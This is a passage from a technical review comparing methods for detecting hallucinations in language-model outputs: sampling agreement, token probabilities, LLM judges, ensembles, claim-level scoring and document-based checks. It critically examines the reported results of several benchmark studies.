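If a service also fixes the temperature, researchers can't search for the one that gives the most informative samples. Kuhn and colleagues got their best rankings at 0.5, while Kadavath and colleagues needed 2.5 to correct a chat model's calibration. A fixed temperature could easily put sampling agreement at a disadvantage.

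Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, class semantic entropy among the methods that need the model's internal probabilities. That holds only for the version with likelihoods. Bouchard and Chauhan use the discrete one with two changes. They add the main answer to its $m$ samples before grouping, and they rescale the entropy to a confidence between 0 and 1:

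$$1-\frac{SE}{\log(m+1)}.$$

For the Winter Olympics question, the pool now holds four answers of "1924", one of "1928" and one of "1932", and the confidence is 0.52. If the main answer were "1928", the confidence would be 0.44. This version therefore depends partly on the main answer, unlike the original discrete version.

### Samples, probabilities and judges on older commercial models

The early version of Bouchard and Chauhan's paper used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school maths problems, AI2-ARC and CSQA contain multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, and NQ-Open and PopQA contain factual questions. The model gave a main answer and fifteen samples for each question. Bouchard and Chauhan then scored the main answers with six forms of sampling agreement, two token-probability scores and two LLM judges (the model that had written the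 answer and a different model).

For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best detector in each family and the tuned ensemble (a weighted average of the detectors) had these F1 scores:

| Question set | Sampling agreement | Token probability | LLM judge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
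| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Sampling agreement beats token probabilities on every dataset, but its best score is the highest of six, while the best token-probability score is the higher of two. The lead is only 0.01 on CSQA and NQ-Open. The ranking within a family of detectors also varies by dataset. By AUROC, the probability of the least likely token was among the best detectors on NQ-Open and near the bottom on GSM8K.

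These F1 scores measure how well a detector recognises correct answers, because the paper treats "correct" as the positive class. Labelling every answer correct gives an F1 of $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the share of answers that are correct. On SVAMP, where 70% are correct, this baseline scores 0.82, far above the best judge's 0.60.

The judges also scored poorly on AUROC. On SVAMP the best of them scored 0.51, about chance, against 0.88 for semantic entropy. This may be partly because the prompt allowed only the replies "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", so the judge could not work through the problem before answering. The replies were converted to scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, which leaves many pairs of answers tied. Bouchard and Chauhan acknowledge that newer models or other prompts may do better, and I expect a judge that can work through the problem to do better on school maths in particular.

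In the final version of November 2025, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Bouchard and Chauhan still claim that a tuned ensemble typically beats its parts. A NeurIPS abstract with almost the same title, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, covers four models on six question sets. The ensemble beat the best single detector in 18 of the 24 cases by AUROC and in 16 by F1. According to the abstract, detectors that use an inference classifier to compare samples are strong baselines but become ineffective when the samples hardly vary. This could happen more often with stronger models, since a model repeats its answers to questions it has learned and perhaps repeats its misconceptions too.

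### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 on the same questions

Chauhan and colleagues tested a larger set of detectors on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten samples per question. Their short-answer questions came from BigMath and OpenR1-Math (maths), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and DROP (questions about a passage, often involving counting). Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the LLM judge, labelled the answers for correctness. Two people checked 400 of these labels; one agreed with 98.8% of them and the other with 96.2%. The check found no sign that the judge favoured its own answers.

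For each model, the table gives the AUROC of the best text-only detector (before the slash) and of the best token-probability score from a single answer (after the slash). The text-only detectors are mainly sampling-agreement methods, but also include verbalized confidence.

| Question set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.796 / 0.744 | 0.775 / 0.722 | 0.798 / 0.839 | 0.748 / 0.847 |
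| OpenR1-Math | 0.688 / 0.697 | 0.832 / 0.617 | 0.783 / 0.806 | 0.739 / 0.713 |
| DROP | 0.673 / 0.686 | 0.651 / 0.687 | 0.715 / 0.696 | 0.644 / 0.625 |
| HotpotQA | 0.828 / 0.769 | 0.766 / 0.736 | 0.704 / 0.732 | 0.747 / 0.748 |
| SimpleQA | 0.816 / 0.611 | 0.845 / 0.542 | 0.840 / 0.842 | 0.778 / 0.781 |

Text-only detectors win 10 of the 20 cases, with 7 of 10 on the Gemini models and 3 of 10 on the GPT models. The difference is clearest on SimpleQA. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, token probabilities are barely better than chance and the best text-only detector leads by 0.30. With GPT-4o, on the same questions and with the same labelling function, the two are level. Testing only Gemini would therefore strongly favour text-only detectors, while testing only GPT-4o would favour token probabilities because they need no extra samples.

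Results can also differ between models in the same family. On OpenR1-Math, text-only detection scores 0.832 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.688 with Flash, although both models solve about nine in ten problems.

All these figures are less certain when a model is accurate, because there are few wrong answers to detect. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 94% of the BigMath questions correctly, so its AUROC rests on about 60 wrong answers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.8 from 60 wrong and 940 correct answers has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The paper reports margins of 0.02 or less for this set, but they cover only the variation across 25 splits of the same 1,000 questions, not the variation from using different questions. Differences between detectors are somewhat more reliable than individual scores because the detectors rate the same answers, but a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 on these sets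 could still disappear with new questions.

The summary figures are also slightly inconsistent. On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best detector of any kind scores 0.818, but the best text-only detector scores 0.828. Because the full list includes the text-only detectors, the two figures cannot come from the same answers. The team probably dropped or resampled some answers between the two analyses, which is another reason to ignore gaps of about 0.01.

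Entropy over samples failed on programs in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, because different programs can all be correct. Chauhan and colleagues instead grouped sampled programs by having a language model judge whether two programs would give identical outputs for every valid input. They used 1,052 programming-contest problems and took the correctness labels from test runs of the code. The best single detector reached an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87, depending on the model. That was the best result among all the detectors they ran on code, so it does not by itself prove that the new grouping made entropy work on programs.

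### What an ensemble adds

Someone with a set of labelled answers need not choose one detector. Bouchard and Chauhan's ensemble averages the detectors' confidence scores $s_k$ with weights that add up to one:

$$s=\sum_k w_k s_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

A search program finds the weights that give the best AUROC or F1 on the labelled answers. If agreement is 0.6, token probability 0.9 and the judge's score 0.5, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined confidence of 0.67.

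On Gemini 1.0 Pro, this ensemble had the best F1 outright only on GSM8K. However, the comparison put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because its weights were set without the test answers, while the best single detector was chosen after the test results were known.

Besides the weighted average, Chauhan and colleagues tested three trained classifiers as ensembles: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. With 70% of each dataset used for training, the best of the four ensembles beat the best single detector in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. The team points out that it chose the single detector by its test results, which favors the single detector. But it also reports the best of four ensembles, which somewhat favors the ensembles in the same way.

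Averaging the detectors' scores raises AUROC by an average of 0.03 over the 20 short-answer cases. This implies that the detectors make partly different mistakes, since averaging scores that fail on the same answers would not improve AUROC.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that text-only ensembles are nearly as effective as full ones, but their figures are less encouraging. The text-only ensemble beats the best text-only detector in 19 of 20 cases. However, it scores 0.03 lower on average than the full ensemble, which also uses probabilities, and that gap is as large as the average gain from combining detectors. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is 0.12. The text-only ensemble also beats the best single detector with unrestricted access in only 10 of the 20 cases. It is still the best option in the table for a user whose interface returns no probabilities.

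The choice of classifier has a less consistent effect. In the early experiments, logistic regression did worse than most of the detectors it combined, but in the 2026 study it had the best balance of performance and stability, and its performance often levelled off after 100 to 200 labelled answers.

A hundred labels may teach a classifier little about errors, because at 94% accuracy only about six of the labelled answers are wrong. Labels from a related dataset can help. When the team trained an ensemble on one dataset and tested it on another of the same kind, such as two sets of maths problems, the ensemble's score fell by at most 0.03 and it still beat the best single detector in 23 of 28 cases. The team did not test training on maths and testing on facts, or training on one model's answers and testing on another's, and warns that the loss there could be much larger.

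### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which changes what the answer's token probabilities mean. Call the reasoning $r$. The probability of an answer to question $x$ is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,r).$$

A token-probability score on the final answer measures only $P(y\mid x,r)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the one reasoning chain that the model wrote. Suppose a model answers 12 in five of ten runs and 15 in the other five, and assigns the final number a probability of 0.99 each time. The token-probability score is 0.99 in every run, but sampling agreement is 0.5 because each sample also generates new reasoning.

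Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro can reason in this way, while GPT-4o was an ordinary chat model. The SimpleQA results fit the argument, since token probabilities fall far behind on both Gemini models but on neither GPT model. This is only suggestive, because the two companies' models also differ in their training and in what their interfaces report. A proper test would run one model with reasoning switched on and off.

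On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best detector overall scored 0.861, compared with 0.688 for the best text-only detector and 0.697 for the best token-probability score. The top detector must therefore either combine samples with token probabilities or ask the model about its own answer. Self-evaluation seems likelier, because combining two weak signals is unlikely to raise the score that much. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no detector beat the best text-only one on the same problems.

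Abbasli and colleagues ran seven methods on three question sets and report that models with chain-of-thought reasoning tend to be better calibrated. But a model that is usually highly confident can become better calibrated just by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at spotting its own errors. The finding therefore does not show whether reasoning helps verbalized confidence catch up with sampling agreement as a detector.

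Applying any of these rankings to medicine would be risky. Chauhan and colleagues mention clinical summaries as an intended use, but their nine datasets cover maths, general facts, reading, code, rivers and edible mushrooms. Even between two sets of general factual questions, the best text-only AUROC for GPT-4o differs, at 0.704 on one and 0.840 on the other. A hospital would have to label a sample of its own model's answers to know which detector to prefer.

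### Agents that work in many steps

An agent is a language model that plans, calls tools such as a search engine, and works towards a goal over many steps. A detector has to rate an agent's run while it is still in progress. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that good confidence scores for single steps do not combine into a good score for the whole run.

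The reason is that errors in different steps are related. Let $A$ and $B$ be the events that two steps are correct. Then

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B)+\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

If each of two steps is correct 90% of the time, multiplying gives an 81% chance that both are correct, but the true chance can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Over ten steps, the chance that every step is correct is 35% if errors are independent and 90% if they always occur together, even when confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step. Lin and colleagues found that step errors were related in real runs.

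One paper proposes measuring calibration error at checkpoints along a run instead of only at the end. Pooling the checkpoints can hide miscalibration. Suppose agents state a confidence of 0.8 both early and late, in equal numbers, and are right 90% of the time at the early checkpoint and 70% at the late one. The pooled error is zero, although the agents are underconfident early and overconfident late. The paper's three experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, showed overconfidence at late checkpoints that the pooled figures concealed.

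In the same experiments, the agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that uses only the current step number. That baseline is very weak, since it contains no information about what the agent has done. It may work because an agent that is still busy at step 40 is often in trouble. Stated confidence has not yet been shown to be a useful detector for long runs, however well it performs on single answers.

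Sampling agreement has its own practical difficulties with agents. Sampling a 50-step run ten times takes 500 steps, and some steps, such as sending an email, have consequences each time the agent repeats them. Two successful runs can also take different actions, so disagreement between them need not signal an error. Comparing only the final results avoids this problem, but by then it is too late to prevent a bad action. Lin and colleagues argue that a useful score would estimate, during the run, whether stepping in at that point would change the outcome. That depends partly on tools and surroundings that the model cannot assess by examining itself.

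## Long answers judged claim by claim

Most of the answers compared so far are a few words long and can be labeled correct or wrong as a whole, but a biography can contain both correct and wrong claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote biographies. A typical biography made about 25 separate claims, of which 65% to 79% were correct, depending on the model. If a model gets 75% of its claims right and the errors are independent, fewer than one biography in a thousand contains no error. Almost every biography would then be labeled wrong, leaving hardly any correct ones to compare them with when calculating AUROC.

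Sampling agreement has a related problem when it compares whole texts, because two biographies of the same person rarely contain the same facts. Semantic entropy therefore tends to put each sample in its own group and come out close to its maximum, whether or not the facts are right. Even with a good overall score, an editor would not know which statement to delete.

*SelfCheckGPT* scored biographies sentence by sentence, but a sentence can mix true and false statements. Later studies therefore mostly score claims, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. In the 2026 biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 72% of its claims right but only 46% of its sentences, because a sentence counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong.

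### From a text to labelled claims

In an example from *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT wrote that Lanny Flaherty is an American actor, born on December 18, 1949, in Pensacola, Florida. A language model splits this sentence into four claims, about his nationality, profession, date of birth and birthplace. The nationality is correct and the date is wrong, so the two claims need separate scores and labels.

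To use token probabilities, the experimenters have to record which tokens express each claim and compute sequence probability over those tokens alone. If the model gave "December" a probability of 0.5, "18" 0.4 and "1949" 0.6, the date gets their product, 0.12. The tokens of the actor's name arguably belong to all four claims, and including them would lower all four scores.

Sampling needs a different kind of matching, because a second biography has its own wording and order. One solution is to have the model write the whole biography again $m$ times and count how many of the new texts $y^{(j)}$ support the claim $c$:

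$$\text{support}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(\text{entail}\mid y^{(j)},c).$$

This method is close to the natural language inference variant of SelfCheckGPT, but it scores claims instead of sentences and averages the probability of support instead of contradiction.

In their 2024 *Nature* experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each long answer into many short ones, which semantic entropy handles well. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), who reimplemented the method in *SeSE*, describe three steps. A language model splits the text into claims and writes several questions that each claim would answer, such as "When was Lanny Flaherty born?". The original model answers each question afresh several times. The experimenters then add the original claim to the new answers, compute semantic entropy over the whole pool and average it over the questions. If six new answers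 all give 1948 while the biography gives 1949, the pool splits 6 to 1 and the entropy is 0.41 nats. If all six repeat 1949, the entropy is zero.

The final step is to label each claim, usually with a procedure called FActScore, which compares the claim with the Wikipedia article on the biography's subject. An LLM judge now does most of the labeling, because every new model writes new biographies and there are too many to label by hand.

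### Token probabilities for claims and entities

Vashurin and colleagues include a claim-level test in their benchmark, with biographies of 100 people in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese. They extracted about 10,400 claims from the texts of four small models and had GPT-4 label them. Sampling methods are missing from this test. In the team's view they cannot work on claims, because a resampled text may diverge too much and omit the claim altogether. The AUROC figures for four of the remaining detectors were:

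| Detector | English, Mistral 7B | English, Jais 13B | Arabic, Jais 13B | Russian, Vikhr 7B | Chinese, Yi 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability, which tries to remove uncertainty about wording, scores highest in every column, tying with P(True) in Chinese. Its lead over plain sequence probability ranges from 0.03 to 0.13. However, several members of the benchmark team had invented this detector, so the caution about inventors' own comparisons applies here too.

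The Russian column also has a problem with its labels. Three people checked a subset of GPT-4's labels in each language, and GPT-4 matched them on 98% of the English claims and 89% of those in the other languages. In the Russian subset, 16% of the claims were false, so at 89% accuracy GPT-4 could have marked at most about 27% of that subset as unsupported. It marked 59% of the full Russian set as unsupported, so the checked claims cannot be typical of the ones that produced the AUROC figures.

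Yeh and colleagues judge units smaller than claims, which they call entities. An entity can be any meaningful unit of text, such as a date, a name or a phrase like "strategic thinking". Their dataset has 157 ChatGPT biographies with 18,785 entities, 15% of them false. To label the entities, they had GPT-4o map FActScore's true and false labels for claims onto the words of each biography, then corrected the result by hand. Seventeen other models computed token probabilities for the biographies, which they had not written. Vashurin and colleagues criticize this design because the text is not what those models would have generated.

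Scores that use only the probabilities at each position, such as likelihood and entropy, flagged too many entities. Two scores that account for context did better: the version of SAR that weights tokens by relevance, and Focus, which concentrates on informative types of words and carries uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones. The choice of score mattered more than the model's family or size.

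The finding that raw probabilities over-predict hallucination depends on the choice of threshold. Yeh and colleagues analysed errors at the threshold with the best F1. If a score carries no information, that threshold flags every entity, because flagging more raises recall without changing precision. The over-prediction may therefore only mean that the score ranks entities poorly, in which case subtracting a constant from every score would not help.

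The better scores also make errors. SAR missed more false entities than the others because it gives little weight to words whose removal hardly changes the sentence, such as "Santa" in "Santa Cruz", even when the place name is wrong. Focus had the best balance between precision and recall, but it sometimes penalized correct words because earlier words were uncertain. Penalizing words that follow uncertain ones probably helps on average in these biographies, where 9% of the first six words in a sentence are false, compared with 36% of the last six.

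Every score performed poorly when errors were rare. In biographies with fewer than 10% false entities, the best F1 was around 0.2. For comparison, flagging every entity would give an F1 of 0.13 if 7% were false.

### Resampled texts and fresh questions

The objection that resampled texts omit claims is accurate, but an omission can itself be evidence. Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of treating omissions. Suppose that of ten new biographies, four state a claim, one contradicts it and five don't mention it. Scoring the claim by the share of texts that support it gives a confidence of 0.4, which treats the five omissions as evidence against it. Scoring it by the share that don't contradict it gives 0.9, which treats the omissions as evidence in its favour.

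Counting support performed best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.09 higher than non-contradiction's. A third version, which compares the probabilities of support and contradiction and ignores that of "neither", usually fell in between. A plausible explanation is that a model includes well-known facts in most of its retellings, while an invented detail tends to appear once. However, a true but minor detail also appears rarely, so counting support will flag it too.

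These results come from 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4o regraded 400 claims from each of four models and agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested similar detectors on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about people from the FActScore dataset and obscure subjects from PopQA. On average, 28% of DeepSeek's claims and 25% of Gemini's were false. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the claims, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The ranges of AUROC across models and datasets in the two studies were:

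| Detector | Zhao and colleagues | Bouchard and colleagues, biographies | Bouchard and colleagues, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in resampled texts | 0.61–0.65 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph score | 0.81–0.86 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Fresh questions | 0.78–0.85 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.79 | – | – |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64–0.68 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |

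The graph and fresh-question rows for Bouchard and colleagues each show the best of several variants. The verbalized figures for Zhao and colleagues come from asking about each claim separately. Asking the model to list its claims and rate them in one go gave only 0.52 to 0.58.

The two studies disagree about which sampling method works better. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, asking fresh questions and measuring semantic entropy ranks second, far ahead of counting support. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, counting support wins easily, and asking fresh questions is often no better than verbalized confidence.

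One likely cause is that Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with each other, while Zhao and colleagues, like Farquhar and colleagues before them, included the original claim in the comparison. If a biography gives 1949 and the model then answers "1948" six times, the new answers agree perfectly, so Bouchard and colleagues' version gives the claim full confidence even though all six contradict it. They also used one question per claim, so a badly chosen question could ruin the score.

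The graph scores raise a different doubt. SeSE, the detector that Zhao and colleagues propose, links each claim to every sampled text that supports it and sorts this network into nested clusters. The score of a claim adds up a term for each cluster $\alpha$ on the path from the whole network down to the claim:

$$\text{SeSE}(c)=-\sum_{\alpha}\frac{g_\alpha}{\text{vol}}\log_2\frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\alpha^-}}.$$

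Here $g_\alpha$ is the number of links that cross the cluster's boundary, $V_\alpha$ is the total number of link ends inside it, $V_{\alpha^-}$ is the same total for the enclosing cluster, and $\text{vol}$ is the total for the whole network. According to the paper, a low score indicates a claim with broad support, but the formula seems to contradict this. In a network of 90 links with no nested clusters, a claim with ten supporting texts scores 0.23, higher than the 0.07 for a claim with two. Either nesting reverses this order or the team's program differs from the printed formula.

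SeSE and the support count also use the same yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-5 mini, yet SeSE's AUROC is 0.20 to 0.24 higher. The support-count baseline in the SeSE paper was probably unusually weak. A graph can add some information, since a claim's score also depends on how well the samples support the rest of the biography, but when Bouchard and colleagues computed several graph scores, the best was within 0.01 of counting support in all ten cases. The SeSE paper also reports no error margins for its long-text results, although the lead over fresh questions is as small as 0.01 on one of the four sets.

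### When splitting decides the result

Bouchard and colleagues ran most of their detectors on whole sentences as well as on claims. On the biographies, counting support scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher than asking fresh questions when judging claims, but only 0 to 0.05 higher when judging sentences. Both tests used the same texts and model, though each sentence got two questions and each claim only one.

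They explain the difference with the example claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. The natural question is what her profession was, but she has several, so the model can correctly answer "comedian" once and "writer" the next time. The disagreement then looks like a sign of error. Asking whether she was an actor would reveal the answer. The full sentence lists all her professions, so a question about it can have a single correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger units, each containing several of these small claims, which may be part of why fresh questions worked better for them. Unit size can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also split their texts into small claims.

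Some claims also stop making sense outside the text. Two team members checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found 13 that needed their context, for example because a pronoun no longer had a noun to refer to. A model that no longer sees the biography can't answer a question such as "Where was he born?" Only one of the 410 claims misstated the text, and three claims were missing, so splitting worked well here. But the check covered only 15 texts and one splitting model.

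Errors in extracting claims from an answer can favour one kind of detector over another. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly wrote that Danny Faure, a former president of Seychelles, had been Minister of Finance, but the extracted claim makes him Minister of Environment and is labelled "false". Resampled biographies are unlikely to support the wrong ministry, so a detector that counts support would flag the claim and be scored as correct, although the model had made no mistake. A token-probability score would use the probability of "Finance" and be penalised for rating a correct word as reliable. If such errors are common in a benchmark, they make sampling look better than it is.

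Matching a claim with the samples can also fail. When Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of deciding whether a text supports a claim, a small inference classifier and BERTScore did poorly, and GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-5 mini. Yet Bouchard and colleagues used a small classifier of the same family and got better results from counting supporting samples than Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. The quality of the matching therefore doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

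### What the extra samples buy

For a biography with 25 claims, counting how many samples support each claim requires ten more biographies, one call to split the text into claims, and 250 runs of a small classifier. Asking fresh questions about each claim takes 176 extra calls, most of them short, when each claim gets one question and six answers. P(True), as Zhao and colleagues ran it, requires ten one-word verdicts per claim, or 250 in all.

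Counting support had a higher AUROC than verbalized confidence in all ten cases that Bouchard and colleagues tested, by 0.10 to 0.17 on biographies and 0.04 to 0.09 on science and geography. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the share of correct ones from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, that removes about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, which suits someone who prefers a shorter text with fewer errors but not someone who needs the details.

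Splitting a text into claims helps less when only one score is needed for the whole text. BERTScore comparisons of entire biographies correlated with the share of correct claims almost as well as the average support per claim did on GPT-4o (0.55 against 0.56) and GPT-4o mini (0.67 against 0.68). On the other three models, averaging support across claims was clearly better.

Sampling is therefore worth the extra computation on biographies when the interface returns only text and the user wants to know which claims to check. The case is weaker when token probabilities are available. None of these four studies ran token-probability scores and sampling on the same claims, so they don't show whether sampling ten extra biographies works better than claim-conditioned probability, which needs no extra samples. The nearest comparison again scores whole biographies. In it, length-normalized sequence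 probability correlated with accuracy at 0.47 and 0.56 on the two GPT models, about 0.1 below averaged support. On both Gemini models the correlation was only 0.03, against 0.69 and 0.73 for averaged support. The two companies' models split the same way on SimpleQA.

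## Sampling agreement against checking with documents

In several of the biography tests, the experimenters labelled claims by comparing them with Wikipedia, but none of the detectors had access to it. Detectors that do use documents have one of two tasks. One is to decide whether a supplied text supports the model's output, such as whether a patient's notes support a summary of them. The other is to decide whether an answer the model gave from memory is true, and for this the detector first has to find evidence.

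A document can support a false answer or fail to support a true one. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, prepared their annotators for both cases. In one example, an answer about a new Pixar film correctly gives Pete Docter's job title, but the sentence counts as unsupported because the article never mentions the title. An answer that repeats a well-known error from the article counts as supported.

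Sampling agreement performs neither check directly. Suppose a discharge note lists a patient's old dose as 5 mg and the new one as 10 mg. A model asked for the current dose reads the wrong line and answers "5 mg" in all ten samples. The samples agree perfectly, so the hallucination score is zero, but comparing the answer with the note would reveal the mistake.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone. A document in the prompt can change that distribution, but the detector never compares the answer with the document. The paper's version for single claims sorts 25 samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy of the three shares. The entropy is zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

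Agreement could still help indirectly if models become less certain when their evidence is poor, but they don't always do so. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a GPT-based system that answers from retrieved documents gave confident answers to 22 of 30 questions when the documents were relevant, and to 19 when they were incomplete. The drop was larger for a Mistral-based system, from 19 to 8. These counts reflect the confidence that the systems expressed in their answers, so they are only a rough guide to how sampling agreement would behave. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that each system had retrieved, and most systems became both less accurate and less certain on two of the three question sets.

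### How TRIVIA+ was built

Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University built a dataset called TRIVIA+ to test detectors on supplied documents. They took questions with reference texts from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches), MS MARCO (web searches), CovidQA (medical articles) and DROP. A large commercial model from 2024, which they cannot name for legal reasons, answered first. To help annotators find more hallucinations in the time they had, they kept questions where this model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. Two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

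The finished dataset has 3,224 answers, 35% of them unfaithful to their document. The documents average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, while none in the three older datasets exceeds 6,000. Only 18% of the commercial model's answers were unfaithful. The team had picked these answers for sharing almost no wording with the reference, so a labelling function based on word overlap would have marked all of them wrong.

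Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark such as "this is based on the article"). For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each answer, and up to four more joined when they disagreed. The team then removed the least accurate annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. Each sentence received the label chosen by the majority, and an answer counted as a hallucination if even one sentence was labelled contradicted or not mentioned. The release also includes four sets of deliberately noisy labels.

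People found the task hard too. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and the chance-corrected agreement among three annotators was 0.46. An LLM judge later reached 75% accuracy on the test answers. Some of the detectors' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

### Results on four datasets

Chen and colleagues ran the inference variant of SelfCheckGPT with three samples at temperature 1, once with a model they call GPT-4-mini and once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the LLM judge, which reads the document, reasons step by step and then judges the answer. Giving the judge worked examples or an automatically improved prompt did not consistently improve its results. They trained Mistral 7B on labelled answers as another detector.

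The other three datasets were HaluEval, RAGTruth and Dolly. HaluEval contains false answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. RAGTruth, which Li and colleagues also use, has hand-labelled answers by six models to web-search questions, and Dolly is a similar set of 100 answers by seven models. Chen and colleagues report F1 with hallucination as the positive class. The column for flagging every answer is computed here from the share of hallucinations $p$, as $2p/(1+p)$:

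| Dataset | Share of hallucinations | Flag every answer | SelfCheckGPT, GPT-4-mini | SelfCheckGPT, Claude | LLM judge | Trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Dolly | 45% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | – |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The RAGTruth share needs explaining, because the paper's dataset summary gives 29.1%. The share in the test can be recovered from the published results. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, a detector misses $p(1-R)$ of all answers and raises false alarms on $pR(1-P)/P$ of them, so

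$$1-\text{accuracy}=p\left[(1-R)+\frac{R(1-P)}{P}\right].$$

SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini had a precision of 0.209, a recall of 0.938 and an accuracy of 0.358, which together imply a hallucination share of $p=0.178$ in the test answers. The other detectors' results give values between 0.177 and 0.184. SelfCheckGPT's F1 score of 0.34 also rules out a share of 29.1%. At that share, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.45. The team chose SelfCheckGPT's threshold to maximize F1 on the test set, and one available threshold flags every answer, so SelfCheckGPT would have scored at least 0.45.

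On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT barely improves on having no detector, because an editor using it would still have to read about four fifths of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 180 are hallucinations. SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini flags about 810 answers and catches 169 of the hallucinations, while the judge flags about 320 and catches 154. The judge also has a higher AUROC (0.83 against 0.58), and the judge had no threshold tuned on the test answers.

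The judge's lead is much weaker on TRIVIA+. Its F1 is 0.02 higher than that of SelfCheckGPT with Claude, but its AUROC is lower, at 0.77 compared with 0.80. AUROC somewhat disadvantages this judge because the judge outputs only yes or no, which leaves many pairs of answers tied. The test set has 645 answers, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.04, and neither gap is large enough to settle the order. On Dolly, which has only 100 answers, the margin is about ±0.1, and all the detectors have similar scores.

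SelfCheckGPT may also have benefited from the mix of errors in TRIVIA+. With GPT-4-mini, it caught 87% of the answers that contradict their document but only 59% of those that add something the document doesn't mention. The judge caught 83% and 74% respectively. A true but unmentioned detail could easily turn up in the samples too, and SelfCheckGPT would then be likely to miss it. The published percentages imply that only about 27 test answers were of the second kind, so the estimates for them are rough, but a dataset with more such answers would probably favour the judge.

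### Whose samples?

Sampling agreement can only show whether a model was guessing if the samples come from the model that wrote the answer. GPT-4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote none of the RAGTruth answers, which came from GPT-3.5, an early GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. In TRIVIA+, Gemma and Mixtral wrote 69% of the answers. On these benchmarks, SelfCheckGPT therefore mostly measures whether a second model agrees with the one that wrote the answer.

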